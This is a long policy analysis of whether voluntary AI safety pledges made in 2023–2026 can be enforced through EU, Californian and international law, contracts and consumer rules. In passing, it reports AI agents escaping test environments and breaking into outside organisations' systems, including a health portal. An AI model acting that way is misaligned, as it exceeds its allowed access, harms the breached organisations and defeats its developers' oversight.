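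OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Domyn have signed both the Code and the Paris Call. The Code's safety chapter applies only to signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. Google signed the Code but not the Paris Call. Meta signed neither, but it must still obey the Act when it puts a model on the European market. Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, which work further from the frontier, are less likely to face the systemic-risk rules.

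The Act also lets the Commission turn some promises into binding commitments. If a developer of a systemic-risk model offers specific measures during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. OpenAI could, for instance, offer to have outsiders test every agent with advanced hacking skills. If the Commission made that offer binding and OpenAI then broke it, the Commission could reopen the case. The measures must address a systemic risk in the EU, and the company has to make the offer. Still, a government that wants the Paris promises to be binding could press the signatory companies to offer them to the AI Office in more exact terms.

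### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Several of 2026's worst incidents involved models that developers were still training or testing, which may make enforcement harder. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised doubts about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

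The doubt arises because the Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Read literally, the Act would not cover an agent that hacked a hospital from inside OpenAI's laboratory if OpenAI had not yet put it on the market.

There are good arguments against that reading. The Act requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if development didn't count. The European Commission says companies must also report such a model while they are still building it. A developer's duties for a model already on sale might also cover later versions it trains from that model. But the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to take it there.

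The definition of a serious incident creates a second difficulty. Under the Act, it includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A brief intrusion that exposed no personal records might not qualify. Here the Code helps, because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with an initial report due within five days. (Disruption of critical infrastructure has the shortest deadline, two days, and serious harm to health or property the longest, fifteen.)

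If OpenAI's agent had broken into a French health portal instead of the Australian one, the company would have had five days to report the breach after becoming aware of it, provided the breach counted as serious and the Act covered the model. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia. The five-day deadline is an improvement on "timely", but it depends on the definitions of a serious breach and a covered model, which OpenAI's lawyers could contest.

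### What did the simplification package change?

The EU amended the AI Act days before the Commission's powers over developers began. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It eased several rules but did not change the duties of general-purpose model developers, as the legal-services company HaystackID noted. Developers also kept an existing grace period, under which models on the market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

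The package did postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products as safety components. This delays the Act's nearest equivalent to a shutdown duty, a requirement that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. But that requirement concerns particular uses and would not have applied to an agent in a laboratory even without the delay.

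Parliament also gave the AI Office more control over products that a developer builds on its own models, including the power to inspect premises, and told the Commission to provide the office with enough staff and money. The package probably made the Paris promises slightly easier to enforce.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 is narrower and has much smaller fines, but it bears directly on the Paris Call because it lets companies write many of their own safety rules and then makes those rules enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines.

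An early dispute showed the weakness of this approach. In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53 companies choose the wording of their own frameworks, and vague promises are hard to enforce even when a statute backs them.

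Incident reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The deadlines are short, but the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that markedly increases the risk of such a catastrophe. The Medicare break-in does not easily fit any of these, so the law probably did not require a report, even though it was in force at the time and OpenAI is based in California.

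California law is clearer than EU law on the internal use of AI models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. California also protects an employee in San Francisco, whom the Paris Call left without a channel for raising concerns, provided that the employee's job is to manage severe risks and the concern is about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. EU whistleblower rules are broader, covering most people who learn of a violation through their work. Employers with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to it within three months. But the EU rules cover only reports of legal breaches, whereas the Paris signatories promised to hear concerns about systemic risks even if no one has broken a rule.

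The state laws apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Microsoft. Most of the other signatory companies are likely to fall below the threshold for computing power, revenue or both. The computing-power threshold may also become less effective over time, since a developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing power can bring that model below it.

President Trump is trying to weaken such laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law without Congress or a judge. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI. The Democrats have since won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according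 to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A bill that simply removed state rules now looks unlikely to pass, though a federal safety law could still replace them.

### Which signatory countries have no such law?

The Paris signatories agreed on the need for "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", according to the copy published by the Dutch government. Three of the nine governments, France, Finland and the Netherlands, have one for frontier models because the AI Act applies throughout the EU. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market and has been preparing to adopt the Act.

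The other countries have fewer legal means of enforcement. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 under which companies are asked to cooperate with the government but face no fines. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models by agreement with their developers, but it has no legal right to demand access. Canada's AI bill died in 2025, although the government has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Bahrain and Sierra Leone do not appear to have any law comparable to the EU's.

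People in these countries benefit indirectly, because a developer that makes a model safer for Europe will usually sell the same model elsewhere. But incident reports go to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento, which don't have to pass them on to those in Ottawa or Freetown. The clause on "strict compliance" with national safety standards will have little effect in these countries until their authorities set or recognise some.

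### Can a public promise be used in court?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. It has done this for years with privacy. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. No law had required Facebook to make the original promises.

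The FTC has mostly pursued AI companies for exaggerating what their products can do. In 2024, for example, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over its advertisements for a "robot lawyer". Some states have gone further and sued over safety. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued the chatbot company Character.AI under consumer-protection law over harm to children. These cases concern products that consumers use, so they are only a partial precedent for enforcing a promise to test whether frontier models can help with bioweapons. A regulator would have to show that the promise was specific enough to mislead people and that it mattered to them.

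European consumer law might make part of the Paris Call enforceable. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company that breaks a code of conduct it has agreed to follow can be found to have misled consumers. The commitment must be "firm" and "capable of being verified", and the company must have told customers that it is bound by the code. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms might be firm and verifiable enough, but the promise on outside evaluation almost certainly is not. A company could also avoid the rule by leaving the Paris Call out of its marketing. Regulators do not seem to have tried to use the rule against an AI developer over a safety pledge.

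Victims can also sue for negligence, but they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A public promise can help with the first part, because a company that promised to take a precaution will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to. Industry custom doesn't settle whether a company took reasonable care, though. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, judges held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none. A developer could likewise be negligent even if it did everything the Paris signatories promised.

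Courts have only begun to apply these rules to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide go ahead, but the parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided what care the company owed. The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting also allege negligence. OpenAI signed the Paris Call after the shooting, so the plaintiffs can't argue that it broke the declaration, but victims of a later disaster could cite it.

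Enforcing safety promises this way usually works only after somebody has been harmed, and it may be useless after the kind of catastrophe the signatories fear most. It also gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, which may explain some of the qualifiers in the Paris text.

### Could governments write the promises into contracts?

A government that buys AI can require safety measures in the contract. If the supplier breaks the contract, the government can stop paying, cancel or claim damages without a new law. The declaration allows for this, since its signatories say that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage companies to put safety first.

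Some signatory governments are well placed to try to enforce the declaration through their ties to AI companies. The French armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, and Canada's reported investment in Cohere would give Ottawa similar leverage. Either government could insist on an outside evaluation before each major release and a named contact for incidents. Both have less influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have many other customers, and a small country like Sierra Leone has almost none.

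In the best-known contract dispute over AI safety so far, the customer wanted safeguards removed. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The dispute shows that contracts can contain real limits on AI, and that a powerful customer may use contracts to remove safeguards as well as to add them.

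### A binding treaty with weak enforcement

One international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom have signed it, and the EU signed for its members, which include France, Finland and the Netherlands. The United States also signed, under President Biden. Bahrain and Sierra Leone are the only Paris governments with no connection to it.

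A state that has signed the convention has no duty to carry it out until the state has ratified it and the convention is in force. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had not reached that number in early 2026.

The convention requires states to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people ways to complain and consider whether to ban some uses. It applies fully to public authorities, but each state can choose how to deal with private companies. States need not apply it to national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also leaves out most research on systems that are not yet in use, which would exempt many of the experiments that went wrong in 2026.

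The convention's enforcement is weaker still. States report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations. Each state must set up or name an independent body to oversee compliance at home. The convention has no inspectors, fines or court of its own. Governments that disagree about its meaning are supposed to negotiate.

The convention would create legal obligations that the Paris Call doesn't, but frontier developers have much more to fear from the AI Office. To improve on existing law, CeSIA's proposed treaty would need its inspectors and licensing authorities. If the nine Paris governments turned their declaration into a treaty with the same wording, developers would still decide when outside testing was appropriate.

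## Have voluntary AI safety promises worked before?

Since 2023, AI companies have made governments safety promises that nobody can enforce, and their record of keeping them is mixed. This only partly supports the critics of the Paris Call, who assume that companies don't keep such promises. The leading developers have done much of what they promised, especially when that meant publishing something. Companies have been less reliable when a promise could slow a release or give outsiders a closer look at their work.

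### The promises to the White House in 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Eight more companies joined in September, including Cohere and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

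Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if those publications showed that it had done what it promised. The two researchers disagreed in about a quarter of the 480 cases, which the whole team then settled.

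The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each out of three, and the other two companies scored lower. The abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, but the results section gives it as 22.9%. If the company scores are correct, the lower figure must be the right one.

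The scores on individual questions are more informative than the averages. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two whose testing covered every area of risk named in the commitments. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

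It is hard to tell how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments. A company gets the same point for testing its models whether it started because of the promise or would have tested them anyway.

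The researchers recommended that future promises be precise, suit each company's line of business, and come with public evidence, such as a report after six months on what the company has done. The drafters in Paris partly followed the second recommendation by giving developers of frontier models their own list of promises, but they did little about the other two. The Paris companies could still choose to publish such reports six months after the signing, on 9 May 2027.

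### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The Frontier Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy explaining how it finds and manages severe risks, by the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest pledge, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The Paris Call's signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork for their declaration but did not repeat that pledge.

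Between six and ten of the original 16 companies met the deadline, depending on whether an incomplete framework counts. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that ten companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. It gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to six companies. But the ten included Meta, which had published a framework a week before the deadline. Six of the original signatories still had no framework for severe risks long after the deadline.

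By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a safety policy, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six had published nothing, including Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its own devices. Mistral was at least ten months past the deadline when Macron's government began planning new promises for it to sign.

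The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, one of the groups that supported the Paris Call. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decision-making. The paper scores each criterion from 0 to 100% and marks companies down for writing that they "may consider" a step rather than promising to take it.

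Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and the median company 18%. Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is so high. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that a young industry may fall short of them. But they also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

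Some of the faults they found also appear in the Paris text. Many companies say they will take steps as serious as pausing development "as appropriate", often without making clear who would decide. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Almost none had a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet, and seven gave no role to internal auditors.

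Cohere's framework also does not cover radiological and nuclear risks, or the risk of models acting autonomously and copying themselves, because the company considered the research on them too immature. Yet in November it signed the Paris declaration, which commits developers to a common framework with a "particular focus" on radiological and nuclear weapons and on loss of control. Cohere may have changed its mind since, or it may expect the common framework to require little of a company whose models are less powerful than OpenAI's.

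### Google and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had a framework and a high score, but it still faced the best-known dispute over a broken promise. It released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a report on safety testing. A short report appeared 22 days later, and fuller details followed later in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments.

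Google answered that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model before launch, and that it had kept its promises. The critics replied that a model anyone can use has been released, even if it is labeled experimental. The Seoul signatories had promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but set no deadline for reporting on individual models. Google's 2023 promise to the White House was more specific, covering reports on all significant new public releases, but it also had no deadline.

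No court, regulator or secretariat could settle the dispute, so each side kept its own view. Google eventually published the report. Journalists and campaigners may have sped this up, or Google may have planned to publish around then anyway. The Paris promise to disclose "known risks" has the same gap, so a signatory that discloses them a month after a release could repeat Google's argument.

### When a company rewrites its own promise

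A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. The Seoul text, available in an online archive of AI policies as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), states that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" as long as they explain the changes publicly. The clause is reasonable, because the science of testing models was immature in 2024 and companies should be free to act on what they learn. But outsiders then have to work out which changes are improvements.

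Elon Musk's company xAI included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its draft safety framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds for hacking. In August it published the final framework, which omitted the specific thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, who report this sequence, add that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document on test results, although it had committed to sharing them. They found that other frameworks had also become weaker or vaguer with no clear justification, and they recommend that companies keep a log of changes and the reasons for them.

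Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many later frameworks. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to halt when safeguards had not kept up. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it promises regular public reports on risk.

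That argument may be correct, but any company could use it against any burdensome promise. OpenAI had made a similar reservation in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure their own risk against that of their competitors, they could lower their standards together.

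Whether Anthropic broke its word to the governments in Seoul depends on how strictly the commitments are read. The text lets a company change its approach to meeting them, but halting when the risk is intolerable is itself one of the commitments. A strict reader would say that the new policy no longer delivers it, while a lenient one would say that the company still sets thresholds and may still halt. As with Google, nobody has the job of deciding whether the company broke its promise. Of all the promises AI companies have made to governments, the promise to halt probably had the greatest potential to prevent a disaster.

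### What do the scores leave out?

These scorecards measure what companies have published. Wang and colleagues gave points only for what companies had disclosed, although the companies had promised public disclosure in just one of the eight commitments. A company could protect its model weights well and still score zero because it chose not to publish details that might help thieves. The low score on security is therefore the least certain result in the study. Some companies did publish something about their security, however, which suggests that others could safely have said more.

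Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. They also checked whether a company had a process but not whether it was any good, so a developer could get credit for a clear threshold that was set too high to catch anything. The rankings also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google in this SaferAI assessment but far behind it in another, by the project AI Lab Watch, because SaferAI's researchers looked only at what the frameworks promised.

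OpenAI and Anthropic lead both scorecards, but they also developed the agents behind several of the best-known break-ins of 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems from a test environment. A reader who had seen only the scorecards would not have predicted this. The incidents do not prove that good scores are worthless, because these two companies run some of the most capable agents, and a company that looks for incidents and reports them will appear to have more of them.

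Outside auditors could narrow the gap between companies' written commitments and their behaviour. It is often unclear whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper, describes reviews in which an independent party would check this. By May 2025 only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

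### The case for promises without penalties

Defenders of the Paris Call can fairly argue that voluntary commitments can be secured quickly. The White House obtained its first commitments in 2023, within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and the Seoul commitments came ten months after that. If a declaration gets even a few companies to start testing earlier, it may do some good before a law could be passed.

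Voluntary agreements also attract parties that would refuse a binding one. The Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI all signed the Seoul commitments alongside American rivals, and they seem very unlikely to accept inspection under a Western-led treaty. However, it was easy for them to sign and then do nothing.

The best argument for voluntary promises is that they can become law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the Seoul commitments were inspired by frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Nine other companies then published their own. When EU officials and California legislators wrote rules for frontier developers, they could point to this existing practice, and both made safety frameworks part of the law. California's statute came a little over two years after a single company introduced such a policy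 in September 2023.

A company would have found it difficult to tell a legislature that such frameworks were impractical after publishing one. Lawmakers could also learn from the early versions. When the Seoul commitments were new, Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

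But voluntary promises do not become law by themselves. Canada's voluntary code was meant to precede a bill, but the bill failed and the code remained. The American commitments of 2023 were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, but Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public promise can give the impression of serious action when a company has changed nothing. Where frameworks did become law, legislators had decided to act, and they might have found another way to regulate if the Seoul summit had never happened.

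### Is high compliance good news?

Scholars of international relations have debated a similar question for decades. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their agreements most of the time. They reasoned that governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and that once a treaty is signed, officials find it simpler to follow the rules than to weigh each decision anew. In their view, when states break treaties, it is usually because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to comply, or change takes time. They therefore recommended clarifying the rules, requiring regular reports and helping states that are struggling to comply, rather than punishing them.

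George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom did not dispute the high rate of compliance, but replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that it might only mean that most treaties require little. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper an agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more punishment it takes to deter cheating. The survival of shallow agreements without enforcement therefore does not show that deep ones can survive without it.

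To use invented figures, suppose that breaking a public promise does $10 million of damage to an AI developer's reputation and has no other consequence. Publishing a report on a new model costs $1 million, so the developer keeps a promise to publish. Delaying a release by two months for outside tests costs $300 million, so it breaks a promise to delay. If its government persuades it to make nine promises of the first kind and one of the second, it will keep 90% of its promises but break the one that mattered.

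The record supports both theories. Two trained researchers reading the same documents disagreed on about a quarter of the White House scores. Wang and colleagues blame much of this on vague wording, the kind of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes had in mind. Lack of capacity is a plausible excuse for a small company such as Stability AI, but not for Apple or Meta.

What companies did and didn't do fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's theory better. Every company described its capabilities, but very few showed that they gave the government inside information. The promise to halt was the deepest, and Anthropic withdrew from it when competition made it expensive. Yet the theory doesn't explain why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview at a commercial cost when no law required it to. People who run companies sometimes act on their beliefs about danger, and a theory based only on incentives and penalties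 doesn't account for that.

The sceptics' theory predicts excellent compliance with the Paris Call, because OpenAI and Anthropic already follow most of its provisions. A minister may announce in a year's time that every company has honoured the declaration, which could be true even if the declaration changed nothing. Comparing each company's practices in November 2027 with those of November 2026 would better show whether it had any effect.

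Chayes and Chayes would expect the promises to fail where terms such as "serious" incidents are undefined and where governments have few specialists. Sierra Leone, for example, may struggle to evaluate a frontier model even if its ministers are sincere. The remedies would be shared definitions, regular meetings and technical help from countries with experienced testers, such as Britain.

The two camps disagree less about what to do next than their dispute suggests. The shallow promises in the Paris Call mostly need clearer wording and someone to collect reports. A deeper promise, such as a binding limit on what a company may release, would need penalties because a company could gain so much by ignoring it. Governments have sometimes strengthened enforcement as their promises deepened. Trade rules, for example, came to affect more of each country's economy, and in 1995 governments founded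 the World Trade Organization with a much stronger dispute procedure than the one it replaced, which the losing country could block.

### The White House accord

Six weeks before the Paris meeting, another group of companies made similar promises in Washington. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.)

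According to Mascellino, the signatories agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including measures to stop them from hacking into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks that those controls work, and the third is an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

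Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the accord at a state dinner the week before and circulated a draft. Meta is one of the companies the accord covers. The text contained no penalties and originally no dates. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

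So far the accord resembles the Paris Call, but on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House added that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

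The accord's dates make it easier to check than anything in the Paris text. On 1 January, a journalist can ask Meta for the name of its auditor. The accord is also firmer on outside scrutiny, since the companies' promise to hire an auditor omits the words "where appropriate". For OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed both documents, the accord partly fills the largest gap in the Paris declaration.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the published commitments don't require the companies to release the findings. The auditors will check whether each company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether its model is safe. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, a conflict of interest that financial auditing has long had too. After the collapse of the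 energy company Enron in 2001 brought down its auditor, Congress created a public body to oversee the auditors of listed companies, but no such body oversees AI auditors.

The table compares the two documents with the earlier record. The first column of scores comes from Wang and colleagues, and the second from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | 2023 White House promises | Seoul framework | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
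|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Signed | Signed |
| Google | 77% | 20% | Signed | No |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Signed | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Signed | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Did not sign | 16% | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | No | Signed |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | No | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | None by late 2025 | No | Signed |
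| Amazon | 67% | 18% | No | No |

Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia also signed only the Paris Call. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI signed neither document.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies to sign both, also have the best scores for earlier promises. This is what one would expect if voluntary agreements mainly attract companies that already do most of what is asked. Companies with the weakest records are harder to reach through voluntary agreements, whereas a law would apply to them without their consent.

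The absences show that the companies were choosing between texts, not simply deciding whether to make promises. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch at which the others agreed the accord, but Microsoft did not sign it. Six weeks later, the company signed the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call. Their reasons are not public, but they may have preferred an agreement with their own government, drafted by a fellow company, to one that also mentions regulation and liability for damage across borders.

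By early December, some of the same companies had signed another set of commitments. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. OpenAI and Anthropic had now endorsed three sets of voluntary commitments in about ten weeks. A company with that many overlapping promises can usually point to one it is keeping, and outsiders have more to track. The organisers could help by agreeing on a single public report covering all three.

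### From Paris to the G20

The British government wants to follow the Paris Call by taking international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20's main attraction is its membership, which includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Only four of the nine Paris governments (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are members in their own right, although the European Union and the African Union also have seats.

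G20 agreements are not legally binding either, so moving the Paris text to the G20 would not make it enforceable. Banking offers a more hopeful precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, a committee of regulators in Basel wrote new rules on how much capital banks must hold, and G20 leaders endorsed them in 2010. The rules had no legal force of their own, but national authorities put them into laws and regulations, and the committee publishes assessments of how faithfully each country has done so. Compliance has been uneven and some countries have delayed parts of the package for years, but large banks hold considerably more capital than before the crisis.

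The Basel rules had advantages that AI standards lack. Regulators already had legal power over banks and had just seen what happened without the central requirement. They could also express that requirement as a percentage, whereas AI testers have no agreed figure to write into a rule. The Paris Call's clause on "strict compliance" with national standards could still work as the Basel rules did if the G20 agreed on a standard and governments then recognised it at home.

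The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block or weaken any text. The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI, but it has agreed to outside auditors and dates for six American companies. Britain might do better to start with those commitments than with the broader language of the Paris Call. It could ask other G20 members to get the same promises from their own developers, and to add a date for publishing the auditors' findings.
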